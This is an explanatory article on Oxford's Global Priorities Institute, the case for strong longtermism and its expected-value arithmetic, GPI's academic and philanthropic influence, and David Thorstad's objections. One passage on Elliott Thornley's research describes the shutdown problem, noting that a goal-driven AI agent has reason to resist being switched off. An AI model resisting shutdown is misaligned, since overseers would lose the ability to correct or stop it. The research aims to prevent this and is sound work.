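# The Global Priorities Institute: its influence and the criticism of its longtermism

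## What was the Global Priorities Institute, and what did it argue?

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford that opened in early 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its staff, mostly philosophers and economists, worked on global priorities research, the academic study of how to do the most good with limited resources. The subject is closely tied to effective altruism, a movement and research field that uses evidence and reasoning to answer the same question. By the end of 2018, GPI had chosen longtermism as its first focus. Longtermists hold that one of the most important moral tasks today is to make the distant future go better.

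Much of the institute's work on the future relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 100 lives therefore counts the same as saving ten lives for certain. The work also deals at length with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. How bad extinction would be depends partly on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with the value of bringing people into existence. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so adding happy people improves it. Someone who holds this view will count the happy lives that extinction prevents as a loss, in addition to the deaths it causes.

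### History, funding and closure

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and its early staff were philosophers, including William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves was director from 2017 to 2022, according to GPI's *Our team*, which means she started slightly before the institute formally opened. GPI's first two full-time postdoctoral economists joined in the 2020–21 academic year, and GPI reported 15 full-time researchers in a January 2022 update.

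Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, became director in 2023. Vivalt wanted more empirical economics and planned to explore psychology and see what the existing teams could contribute on artificial intelligence (AI). GPI later set up a small psychology team and published on AI risk and the possible moral status of digital minds. Vivalt resigned for personal reasons almost two years after arriving, and Adam Bales, a philosopher already on the staff, was to serve as acting director.

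According to the University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens*, GPI's initial funding included over £2 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that supports effective altruism, as well as commitments of over £1 million from the financier Luke Ding and £1 million from the investor Shamil Chandaria. The *Global Priorities Institute* entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, lists Open Philanthropy's seed grant as £2 million, while Open Philanthropy's own *Global Priorities Institute* page lists £2,410,953 over five years, awarded in February 2018. The figures probably differ because Open Philanthropy supplemented the grant in August 2019 and then updated the recorded amount. It later recommended two separate grants of almost the same size as the first, £2,391,333 over four years in 2021 and £2,395,000 in October 2023. The six grants that Open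 Philanthropy lists for GPI, from 2018 to October 2023, total about $17.6 million.

The reason GPI closed is not publicly known, and its closing web page gave the date but no explanation. Vivalt's earlier message mentioning the resignation does not explain the closure either. In it, Vivalt wrote that funding was tighter than before and that this called for some different decisions at the margin. But Vivalt was replying to a commenter who had attributed the institute's changes to money, and called that picture misleading. Open Philanthropy was not the only funder, and GPI had cut back a student fellowship mainly because it took so much of researchers' time.

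Readers may confuse GPI with the Future of Humanity Institute, a separate Oxford centre that Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Both belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, and for a time they shared a building. The Future of Humanity Institute shut on 16 April 2024. By its own account, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, the faculty had decided not to renew the contracts of the institute's remaining staff. That explanation applies only to the Future of Humanity Institute.

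### What strong longtermism claims

GPI's central statement of longtermism is *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves, its first director, and MacAskill, its best-known researcher. They circulated a first version in 2019, revised it in 2021, and published it in 2025 as a chapter of the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism*. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) go well beyond ordinary longtermism, arguing that nothing about what people do now matters more than its effect on the far future. The philosopher Toby Ord, a longtermist himself, rejected strong longtermism in an October 2024 comment on *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making?* He regretted that the paper on it had appeared before any defence of the weaker view, which he considers much more widely held.

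The axiological version of the thesis is about which options are best. It holds that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and brings much larger benefits then than in the near future. The deontic version holds that in those decisions, people ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and brings much larger benefits then than in the near future. "The far future" means everything after some surprisingly distant date, such as 100 years from now. "Best" means best given the information available at the time of choosing.

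Greaves and MacAskill think the most important decisions are how a society or an individual spends money that is not restricted to a particular cause, and which career an individual chooses. They do not claim that far-future effects dominate every choice, or that near-term benefits are small in absolute terms.

They support the axiological thesis with an intermediate claim about the benefit ratio, which is that the greatest far-future benefit attainable without net near-term harm is many times the greatest attainable near-term benefit. Suppose the best far-future option offers 100 units of benefit and no near-term option offers more than one. Any option within 10% of the best overall must then be worth at least 90 units. At most one of those can come from the near term, so at least 89 must come from the far future. The dispute is therefore about whether the benefit ratio really is large.

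### The arithmetic

As their near-term example, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets against malaria. GiveWell, which assesses charities by cost-effectiveness, estimates that bednets save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill leave out any long-run effects of the lives saved.

For the far-future side, Greaves and MacAskill need the expected number of future lives. If humanity stays on Earth for about as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries, the total is 10<sup>14</sup>. Settling the Solar System would allow 10<sup>27</sup> lives, and settling the Milky Way 10<sup>36</sup>, or 10<sup>45</sup> if conscious digital beings are possible. An average over such scenarios depends almost entirely on the largest one given any credence. A 50% chance that there are no future people only halves the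 expected number, whereas a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with biological humans adds 10<sup>32</sup> to it. Greaves and MacAskill use 10<sup>24</sup> as their main estimate, which they consider too low if anything. They also give a low estimate of 10<sup>18</sup>, and a restricted one of 10<sup>14</sup> for readers who give no credence to space settlement or digital minds.

Their most concrete example is asteroid detection. The chance that an undetected asteroid of more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in the next 100 years is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would let humanity remove 5% of that risk, through deflection or through bunkers and food stores. Finding the remaining asteroids would therefore lower the risk of extinction by

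1/150,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 300 billion.

The search would cost at most $1.2 billion, or 12 million lots of $100, so each $100 reduces the risk by about 2.8 × 10<sup>-19</sup>. Multiplied by 10<sup>24</sup> future lives, that is about 280,000 lives, which the paper rounds to 300,000. The same $100 spent on bednets would save 0.025 lives.

On the low estimate the same $100 saves 0.3 lives, still some eleven times better than bednets. On the restricted estimate it saves 0.00003, and bednets win by a factor of about 900. The two options break even at roughly 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, far more than an Earthbound humanity with a mammal's lifespan would ever see. Greaves and MacAskill run the same calculation for other spending, with these results in lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100:

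| Spending | Main estimate (10<sup>24</sup>) | Low estimate (10<sup>18</sup>) | Restricted estimate (10<sup>14</sup>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

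Only the AI row beats bednets in every column, but it also has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for it. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 5% median in a survey of AI researchers, and estimate without further data that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1% of such catastrophes.

### Why the effects should last

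A large future supports the argument only if people can influence it. An act's unpredictable good and bad long-run effects might cancel in expectation, or "wash out." Greaves and MacAskill accept that this happens with many decisions, so they look for persistent states, which are conditions the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. Extinction is the obvious example, since humanity would not evolve again. Another is a world controlled by a superintelligent AI, or by a dictator who uses one to entrench an ideology. If an action today changes the odds of ending up in a good or bad persistent state, its effect lasts as long as the state does.

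They add that a society unsure what to fund could pay for research into the question, or invest its money until a good opportunity appears. A critic who thinks the far future is too hard to influence must then hold both that nothing useful can be done now and that nobody is likely to find anything useful later. This makes the critic's position harder to defend, though it assumes that later governments and donors would act on what the research found.

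### Other moral views

The calculations assume the total view and that we should maximise expected value. Greaves and MacAskill then relax those assumptions. They argue that risk aversion strengthens their case, because the spending in question guards against catastrophe. Person-affecting views, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, are harder to accommodate. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later never exist, so extinction is not worse for them. Greaves and MacAskill concede that on such views preventing extinction may do less good than providing bednets. They turn instead to AI, where a large population exists either way and the spending would affect how well it lives. They give the same reply to readers who expect the future to contain more bad than good.

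One assumption they call near-essential is that wellbeing counts equally whenever it occurs. Even a modest discount would defeat the argument, because at 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for about a twenty-thousandth of a life today. Nearly all moral philosophers accept the assumption, and it has considerable support among economists.

Greaves and MacAskill discuss cluelessness at greater length. To be clueless is to be unable to say even roughly whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad overall. They imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who could not have foreseen the scientific revolution and might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. They respond that a choice can be rational on the information available even if important considerations are missing from it. The medieval longtermists could have said the same, and a choice that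 is rational in this sense may still do no good.

The last difficulty is fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to any certain modest good. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion lives has a higher expected value than saving a thousand lives for sure. Greaves and MacAskill think this is one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail. They reply that every theory that avoids fanaticism also has strange implications, and that the relevant probabilities are not so small anyway. People wear seat belts against one-in-a-million risks, and $1 billion spent on AI safety might have a one-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. But the probability for the asteroid search, one in 300 billion, is far below the seat-belt figure even for a whole society, and they accept that the case is less clear for an individual donor.

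### From what is best to what one ought to do

Someone who is not a consequentialist can agree that an option is best but deny any duty to choose it. Greaves and MacAskill address this with an argument from stakes, which holds that one ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal of value is at stake, no serious moral prohibition applies, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They say the most important decisions today meet those conditions. The principle is modest and leaves room for absolute prohibitions. In a footnote, they deny that strong longtermism would justify atrocities for the long-term good.

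A non-aggregationist would object that tiny expected benefits to each of very many people do not add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill answer that citizens can have a duty to vote, or to fight in a just war, even though the expected benefit to any one other person is tiny. They also note a referee's objection that in none of their examples does the agent pass up a chance to save many identified people, as moving money from bednets to the far future may require.

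### The premises that carry the weight

The main estimate puts the asteroid search ahead of bednets by a factor of about ten million, so correcting one input by a factor of a hundred would not change the ranking, and an objection has to challenge something more basic. In their conclusion, Greaves and MacAskill say the weakest points are the cost-effectiveness figures, the treatment of cluelessness, and the use of expected value where probabilities are tiny.

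The figure for future lives belongs on that list. Surviving an asteroid this century is worth 10<sup>24</sup> lives only if no later disaster soon wipes out humanity. The argument therefore requires a small but not negligible credence that existential risk will fall to a very low level and stay there for a very long time. David Thorstad, a former GPI researcher, has pressed this point in particular. The extinction examples also assume the total view, or something close to it, and that future lives will on average be well worth living. The deontic conclusion requires that small benefits to many people add up to an obligation.

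Greaves and MacAskill point to AI in answering readers who doubt the total view, give no credence to space settlement and digital minds, or distrust very small probabilities. They calculate that this answer would fail if there were 10<sup>14</sup> future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that chance. AI safety would then save 0.001 lives per $100, fewer than bednets do. They call that combination of figures unreasonable, but acknowledge that the matter is contentious.

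## How far did it change universities, What We Owe the Future and effective altruism?

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) hoped to change what other academics worked on and how effective altruists used their money, but in its January 2022 update, four years after opening, it said it lacked quantitative indicators of progress beyond crude ones such as the number of papers published. It had begun designing better measures in 2021 but paused the project when its research manager resigned. Anyone judging its influence has to rely on publication lists, syllabuses and statements by people who used its work.

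### Universities

GPI's staff wrote or co-wrote papers in some of the most selective philosophy journals. The institute's closing publication list includes five of these papers in *Noûs*, two in *Ethics* and two in *The Journal of Philosophy*. The editors of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Thorstad, Greaves and Jacob Barrett, all worked at GPI, but 29 of the 33 chapters promised by January 2022 were to come from outside authors.

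The record in economics is thinner. The list has papers in *Econometrica*, the *American Economic Review* and the *Journal of Political Economy*, but none has an author from GPI's staff. Research affiliates wrote all but one, which was by an outside contributor to GPI's working paper series. These papers suggest that established economists were willing to associate with GPI, but they are weak evidence that GPI caused the research.

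GPI held 20 academic workshops in its seven years. In 2020–21 it ran three, all online, which drew 118 philosophers and 61 economists from outside GPI. Of these, 25 philosophers and 23 economists gave presentations. Attendance is weak evidence of influence, and GPI noted that meeting online had made it easier to join. Five of that year's eight senior visitors were either collaborating with GPI researchers or pursuing closely related projects of their own, which is stronger evidence. GPI also trained economists about to start doctorates, and it lists 14 placements at universities including MIT, Stanford, Chicago and Oxford. Those placements are better evidence of the quality of the training than of any lasting interest in global priorities.

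GPI's influence on universities is most directly visible in courses. MacAskill and the GPI philosopher Christian Tarsney taught an Oxford graduate seminar in 2019. Their syllabus, *Topics in global priorities research* (2019), opened with a draft of the longtermism paper, with Greaves as a guest. Two years later the philosopher Shelly Kagan taught a seminar at Yale. He wrote in his published reading list, *Ethics and the Future*, that MacAskill and Tarsney's choice of readings had helped him tremendously. GPI researchers wrote four of the five required readings for his week on moral duties and prohibitions. But Kagan credited a student, Joshua Monrad, with persuading him that the topic deserved a seminar, and the week on the basic case for longtermism relied heavily on work from outside GPI.

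Eight of the 13 topics in *Seminar on Longtermism*, the philosopher Jake Nebel's graduate course at the University of Southern California, have a main reading by a GPI researcher. Open Philanthropy, GPI's funder, recommended $33,000 to develop the course. According to *New Princeton course on longtermism* (2023), Open Philanthropy also supported a Princeton seminar, co-taught by Adam Elga, that began with Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and took half its title from the book. Manley's *upcoming courses* lists a graduate seminar at Michigan on the future of humanity, but the title alone does not show that GPI influenced it. The 14 courses in Stafforini's *Courses on longtermism* are not clear evidence of GPI's influence either. Several of them, such as one at Yale on global catastrophe since 1750, are about disasters in general.

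Citation counts would not settle how persuasive GPI was, because a paper attacking strong longtermism adds as much to the count as a paper defending it. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, lists *The Case for Strong Longtermism* and *What We Owe the Future* as the canonical defences of longtermism, followed by five works containing key objections, four of them by GPI researchers. The institute gave academic philosophy a new debate and supplied much of both sides of it, which is a real achievement but not the same as persuading the profession.

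Some of that work continues at the London School of Economics (LSE). Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, reported in October that the foundation Good Ventures had given LSE $5.3 million for a Global Priorities Research Group. Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, both formerly of GPI, lead the group. It is hiring two postdoctoral researchers for four years each, preferably starting in September 2027, according to LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*. Greaves and Tarsney are among the speakers at its first workshop, on 16 and 17 December 2026.

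The group focuses mainly on the effects of transformative AI, although the job advert describes the ability to research these as desirable rather than essential. PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists the workshop's themes as AI, how to weigh effects on different kinds of minds, and the foundations of ethical prioritisation. Neither the advert nor the workshop notice mentions longtermism.

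### What We Owe the Future

MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022, and GPI counted it among its own publications. The book defends ordinary longtermism rather than the strong version. MacAskill argues that future people matter morally, that there could be very many of them, and that people today can make their lives better.

To compare ways of doing so, MacAskill uses a framework with three factors. Persistence is how long a state of affairs lasts once an event has brought it about. Contingency is the share of that time that would not have happened without the event. Significance is the average value, per year, of the extra time. Multiplied together, they give the value the event adds:

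value added = significance × persistence × contingency.

Suppose a campaign wins a reform worth 10 units a year, and the reform lasts 200 years. Without the campaign, it would have come 50 years later and lasted 150 years. The reform's significance is then 10, its persistence is 200, and its contingency is 50/200, or 0.25. Multiplying the three shows that the campaign adds 500 units, which is 50 extra years at 10 units each. If the reform would have come at the same time anyway, its contingency and the value added would both be zero, however good the reform. This is why the history of slavery matters to MacAskill, who argues in the book that abolition may not have been inevitable.

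*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022), a GPI technical report, sets out the framework formally. In its example, a state of affairs is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods, and an event makes it exist in all four instead of only the second and third. Persistence is 4 and contingency is 1/2. Significance is 4.5, the average value of the two added periods (1 and 8). Multiplying the three gives 9, the value the event adds. Using the average over all four periods, 3.75, would wrongly give 7.5.

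Uncertainty makes the method easier to misuse. Suppose each year of a reform is worth one unit and there are two equally likely cases. In one, the reform lasts 1,000 years but would have happened anyway. In the other, it lasts ten years and depends entirely on the campaign. The campaign's expected benefit is five units, but someone who multiplied the average persistence (505) by the average contingency (0.5) would get about 250. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this error by defining contingency as the expected extra time divided by the expected total time. Here that is 5/505, which multiplied by 505 gives five units.

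They also say the definitions make most intuitive sense when an event prolongs a state of affairs without changing how good it is. They sketch an alternative that treats the probability that the state exists at all as a separate factor, which may better suit small changes in humanity's chance of survival.

The framework is clearly linked to GPI, but the book did not take it from an earlier GPI paper. The current version of the technical report is dated August 2022, the month the book came out, and is presented as an explanation of the framework as it appears in the book. MacAskill wrote the book and co-wrote the report. Aron Vallinder, the report's third author, worked at the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, a separate organisation that MacAskill says he founded in 2016. MacAskill was its director in 2022, and it shared a building with GPI, so dividing the credit between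 the two organisations is close to guesswork.

GPI may have influenced the book in other ways. MacAskill claims in it that few people will ever have as much power over the future as people alive today. He had addressed the same question, more sceptically, in his GPI paper *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*. The book also discusses whether it is good to create happy people, a subject Greaves, Thomas and Mogensen had all written about. However, shared subjects and colleagues do not establish that any one paper changed the book.

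The central ideas are older than GPI. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99% of people, and that the difference between those two wars is greater than the difference between the second and peace. Kagan says in a reading list that longtermists regularly quote the passage. Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that the number of possible future lives makes reducing existential risk overwhelmingly important. Ord presented the case to general readers in *The Precipice* (2020). GPI contributed by making these ideas more exact and testing them against objections.

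### A fund that waits

GPI was aware that academic success might not help anyone decide where to give. In its plans for 2022, it warned that its research could become too "ivory-tower", meaning it would follow the concerns of academics rather than those of people making practical decisions. It intended to build direct contacts with those people and to publish short, accessible summaries of its main papers.

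The clearest case of GPI research changing practice had already begun by then. Philip Trammell, an economist at GPI, studied when philanthropists should spend their money. In one working paper he modelled donors who fund the same public good but differ in patience, meaning how much they discount later benefits. He found that in a variety of circumstances, patient donors do best to invest everything for a long time before spending any. This is partly because impatient donors are already funding the good now, while an untouched fund keeps growing. At 5% a year, $1 million becomes about $130 million in a century. Trammell also found that the relative gain from this strategy can be extremely large when patient donors start with only a small share of the money.

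Founders Pledge, a charity that encourages entrepreneurs to give away part of their profits, turned the idea into an investment fund in 2021. Its *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes nearly two years of preparation and $1 million in initial donations. The managers may wait years, decades or centuries for an exceptional opportunity. In *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the charity says that Trammell's research on timing inspired its own research on patient giving. Trammell sits on the management committee, as do Eva Vivalt, GPI's former director, and Luke Ding, one of GPI's first donors.

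The causal chain is therefore well documented, but the fund holds only about $3.25 million, less than a fifth of what Open Philanthropy gave GPI itself. Founders Pledge plans to turn the fund into an independent charity once it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. The fund makes one token grant a year to keep in practice at grantmaking, and the three listed so far total just under $10,000. The latest, in September 2025, went to METR, which measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing. Fast AI progress is a problem for a fund of this kind, because money held for the next century would be spent too late if the next decade is the decisive period.

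### The turn to AI

Most of effective altruism's longtermist money and talent has gone to AI, where GPI's influence is much harder to isolate. The movement was interested in AI before GPI had published anything. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* dates the Long-Term Future Fund, which made early grants in AI safety, to 2017. Greaves and MacAskill later gave donors interested in AI a rigorous argument, in which AI safety had the highest estimated number of lives saved per dollar. This plausibly reassured people who already leaned towards AI, but there is no documented decision comparable to the one at Founders Pledge.

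The people and organisations around GPI have since moved further in the same direction. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, has shifted its focus towards AI. By the time it interviewed MacAskill about his own change of priorities, he was a researcher at Forethought, which now studies the transition to advanced AI. In 2026, EA Funds closed the Long-Term Future Fund and opened a Transformative AI Fund, whose scope largely overlaps with that of the old fund. The old fund had a broadly longtermist remit but had mostly funded work on AI risk for several years.

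In 2025, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wound down the team responsible for setting priorities among catastrophic risks. The team's former lead said on the EA Forum that it had done little cause prioritisation in practice, that the specialists running each grant programme knew their areas better, and that the leadership thought the team's staff would be more useful elsewhere. This explanation suggests that the closure was not a retreat from the kind of question GPI asked, though it may look like one.

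GPI also contributed to AI research. The philosopher Elliott Thornley worked on the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable AI agent that will not resist being switched off. An agent with a goal normally has a reason to resist, since it cannot pursue the goal once it is off. Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. He argues that such an agent, having no preference for running longer, would not give up anything to delay shutdown. If the proposal works, it is useful whether or not longtermism is true.

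GPI's work on digital minds has left a more visible legacy. Patrick Butlin of GPI co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) with Jeff Sebo, Jonathan Birch and others, and Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed experts on when digital minds might appear. Sebo and Birch are due to speak at the LSE group's workshop, and the group plans to study how to compare the interests of humans, animals and possibly artificial beings. Tarsney has joined the core team of a new initiative on artificial consciousness at the University of Toronto.

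### Why longtermism receded

Effective altruists have offered two main explanations for why they now talk less about longtermism. One is the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, in November 2022, about three months after *What We Owe the Future* came out. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had financed the Future Fund, a large longtermist grantmaker that MacAskill advised, according to 80,000 Hours. The scandal cost the movement a major source of money and led people to associate longtermism with fraud. The other is that AI advanced faster than expected, and researchers who had worked on the case for longtermism decided that more direct work on AI was now more valuable.

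The second explanation seems to account better for where people went. FTX gave them a reason to drop the label, but reputational damage does not explain why so many chose AI. When the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund gave their reasons for closing it, they did not mention FTX. They cited the arrival of other AI safety funders, better uses of their own time, and the legal difficulty of making unusual grants through their parent charity.

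Faster AI progress also makes longtermism less necessary as an argument for funding AI safety. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive. Greaves and MacAskill's figures put the risk at 0.1% and have $1 billion of spending remove 1% of that risk. The money would then save 80,000 present lives in expectation, or 0.008 per $100. Bednets would save more, at 0.025 lives per $100, so a donor would need to count future generations to prefer AI safety. But at a 5% risk, the median in the survey of AI researchers that they cite, the same spending would save 0.4 present lives per $100, 16 times as many as bednets. The 1% figure is still a guess, but a donor who accepts it and thinks the risk is a few per cent has enough reason to fund AI safety without counting future generations.

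Carl Shulman and Thornley argued in their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the interests of people alive today, already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

MacAskill is still concerned with the far future. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought, MacAskill (2025) treats the expected value of the future as roughly the chance that we survive multiplied by how good the future is if we do. If the chance of survival were 80% and the future were likely to achieve only a tenth of its potential, making survival certain would raise the total from 0.08 to 0.1, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 0.16. In one essay he returns to the worry that such improvements would fade over time, and argues that several plausible near-term events would have lasting and predictable effects.

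## Do David Thorstad's objections defeat the case for longtermism?

David Thorstad was a postdoctoral fellow at GPI from 2020 to 2023. He told the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that he started working on longtermism because it was part of the job. He later co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*, and he now teaches philosophy at Vanderbilt University and writes a critical blog, *Reflective Altruism*. He has some sympathy with the idea that the future matters, but rejects the claim that improving it is the most important thing anyone can do now.

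Thorstad's case rests mainly on three papers. In two of them he grants the total view and the use of expected value, so a longtermist who accepts both has to answer his quantitative arguments.

### Pessimism about risk

Many longtermists think existential risk is high. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* that high risk usually makes prevention less valuable, even though it would seem to make it more valuable.

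He starts from a model of Ord's. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing has value after extinction. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next one as well is (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r.

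At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only 4v. At 0.1% it is 999v.

Now let someone cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The cut is therefore worth

f × r × v/r = f × v,

whatever the level of risk.

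If the risk r is 20% and prevention cuts it by a fraction f of 10%, the risk falls to 18% and the chance of survival rises by two percentage points. Survival is worth 5v, so the gain is 2% of 5v, or 0.1v. If the risk were 2%, the same proportional cut would raise the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, but survival would be worth 50v, so the gain would still be 0.1v. A higher risk makes the cut larger in percentage points, but it lowers the value of survival by the same factor because the expected future is shorter.

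If a century holds ten billion lives, a tenth of a century is still worth a billion, so the result does not make prevention worthless, but it does change the comparison with bednets. Under a constant 20% risk, the asteroid search in Greaves and MacAskill's paper, their most concrete example, would save about 0.00000001 lives per $100, and bednets would save nearly two million times as many. Using their figures, work on AI safety, their strongest example, would save 0.05 lives per $100, only twice as many as bednets.

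Thorstad then tries assumptions more favorable to longtermism, and under all of them pessimism about risk lowers the value of prevention. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, the 10% cut is worth 0.5v at a 20% risk and 50v at a 0.2% risk. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth 4.5v and 49,950v respectively. Even a 10% cut in the risk of every future century is worth only five-ninths of v when the risk is 20%.

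A constant 20% extinction risk per century has the same effect as discounting the future by about 0.22% a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, points out that economists commonly discount for the possibility that everyone will be dead. This kind of discounting does not assume that later lives matter less.

What can rescue the pessimist is a time of perils, in which risk is high now but falls to a very low level and stays there if humanity survives. If the perils last N centuries and the risk then drops to q, the cut is worth

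fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + fr(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × v(1 − q)/q.

The first term can never exceed fv. The second is the added chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it can be enormous. Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in a 20% risk, measured in centuries of present value, depend heavily on both N and q:

| Later risk per century (q) | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
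|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

He compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Protection is worth a great deal if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting humanity to become safer are weak. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad says they give little detail about how this would reduce risk. Greater unity, for example, would make governments care about the whole world's losses. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so for them the stakes would grow at most twentyfold, which is much less than the argument requires.

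Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety until existential risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology, and that it assumes societies spend the right amount on safety. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000. An engineered pandemic or a hostile AI could probably reach Mars too, and the distances between stars would protect humanity only after many millennia.

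The paper does not assess the defence that matters most to many longtermists today, which is that advanced AI could itself manage the remaining risks. Thorstad mentions it in a footnote but says it is too difficult to address in the space of a paper. This is a large omission, because he argues that no good case for the time of perils exists.

In an earlier version of the argument, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false." The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes the more general objection that a hypothesis can be probably false and still dominate an expected value. On Thorstad's figures, a 1% credence in two dangerous centuries followed by a 0.01% risk adds 1.6v to the value of the cut, sixteen times the cut's value under constant risk. In the GPI paper *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson calls Chappell's counter-argument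 persuasive.

Chappell is right about the published argument. Thorstad has to show that the probability is negligible, and calling the evidence "inconclusive", as the later version does, is not enough. Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid search is as cost-effective as bednets if the expected number of future lives is about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If lasting safety and expansion into space would bring 10<sup>24</sup> lives, a one in 11 million chance of achieving both would be enough.

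Thorstad tried to fill this gap in a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He notes that the hypothesis combines three strong claims: risk is 10–20% this century, it will soon fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a million years or more. He compares the hypothesis to a "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever. There are countless such stories about the future, and most must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another.

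Comparing the time of perils to endless carols is unfair. As David Mathers commented under *Epistemics (Part 10)*, people generally want humanity to survive and will keep trying to make it safer, whereas hardly anyone wants endless carols. Thorstad's point about duration is better, since nobody has evidence of any human arrangement lasting a million years. But saying with more than 99.99999% confidence that safety will not last is also a strong claim.

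### The moral mathematics

Thorstad (2023) criticizes estimates that longtermists had already published. The paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, appeared in *Ethics* in 2024. One of the estimates comes from Nick Bostrom's example of a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which gives 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a century each. Bostrom inferred that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

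That multiplication works only for cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point in the billion years. People today mostly influence period risk, the chance that it happens in their own century. If the risk is r in each of N centuries, the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk would have to be about two in a million in each century. That is about 100,000 times lower than the 20% that pessimists accept for this century.

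Thorstad recalculates Bostrom's estimate, assuming that existential risk is the same every century. At 20% per century, the expected number of future lives drops from 10<sup>16</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>9</sup>. At 1% it is about 10<sup>11</sup>, and at 0.1% about 10<sup>12</sup>. With a 20% risk, reducing this century's risk alone by a millionth of a percentage point saves 50 lives in expectation instead of 100 million.

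The second mistake is to ignore background risk, meaning all the other dangers that remain after a project has reduced one of them. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1%. In their most favourable model, this costs between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad adds a background risk of 20% and counts only the reduction in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. His benchmark for global health charities is about $100. With a background risk of 1%, the cost is at most $50, which is still below that benchmark. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's other two models give much higher costs.

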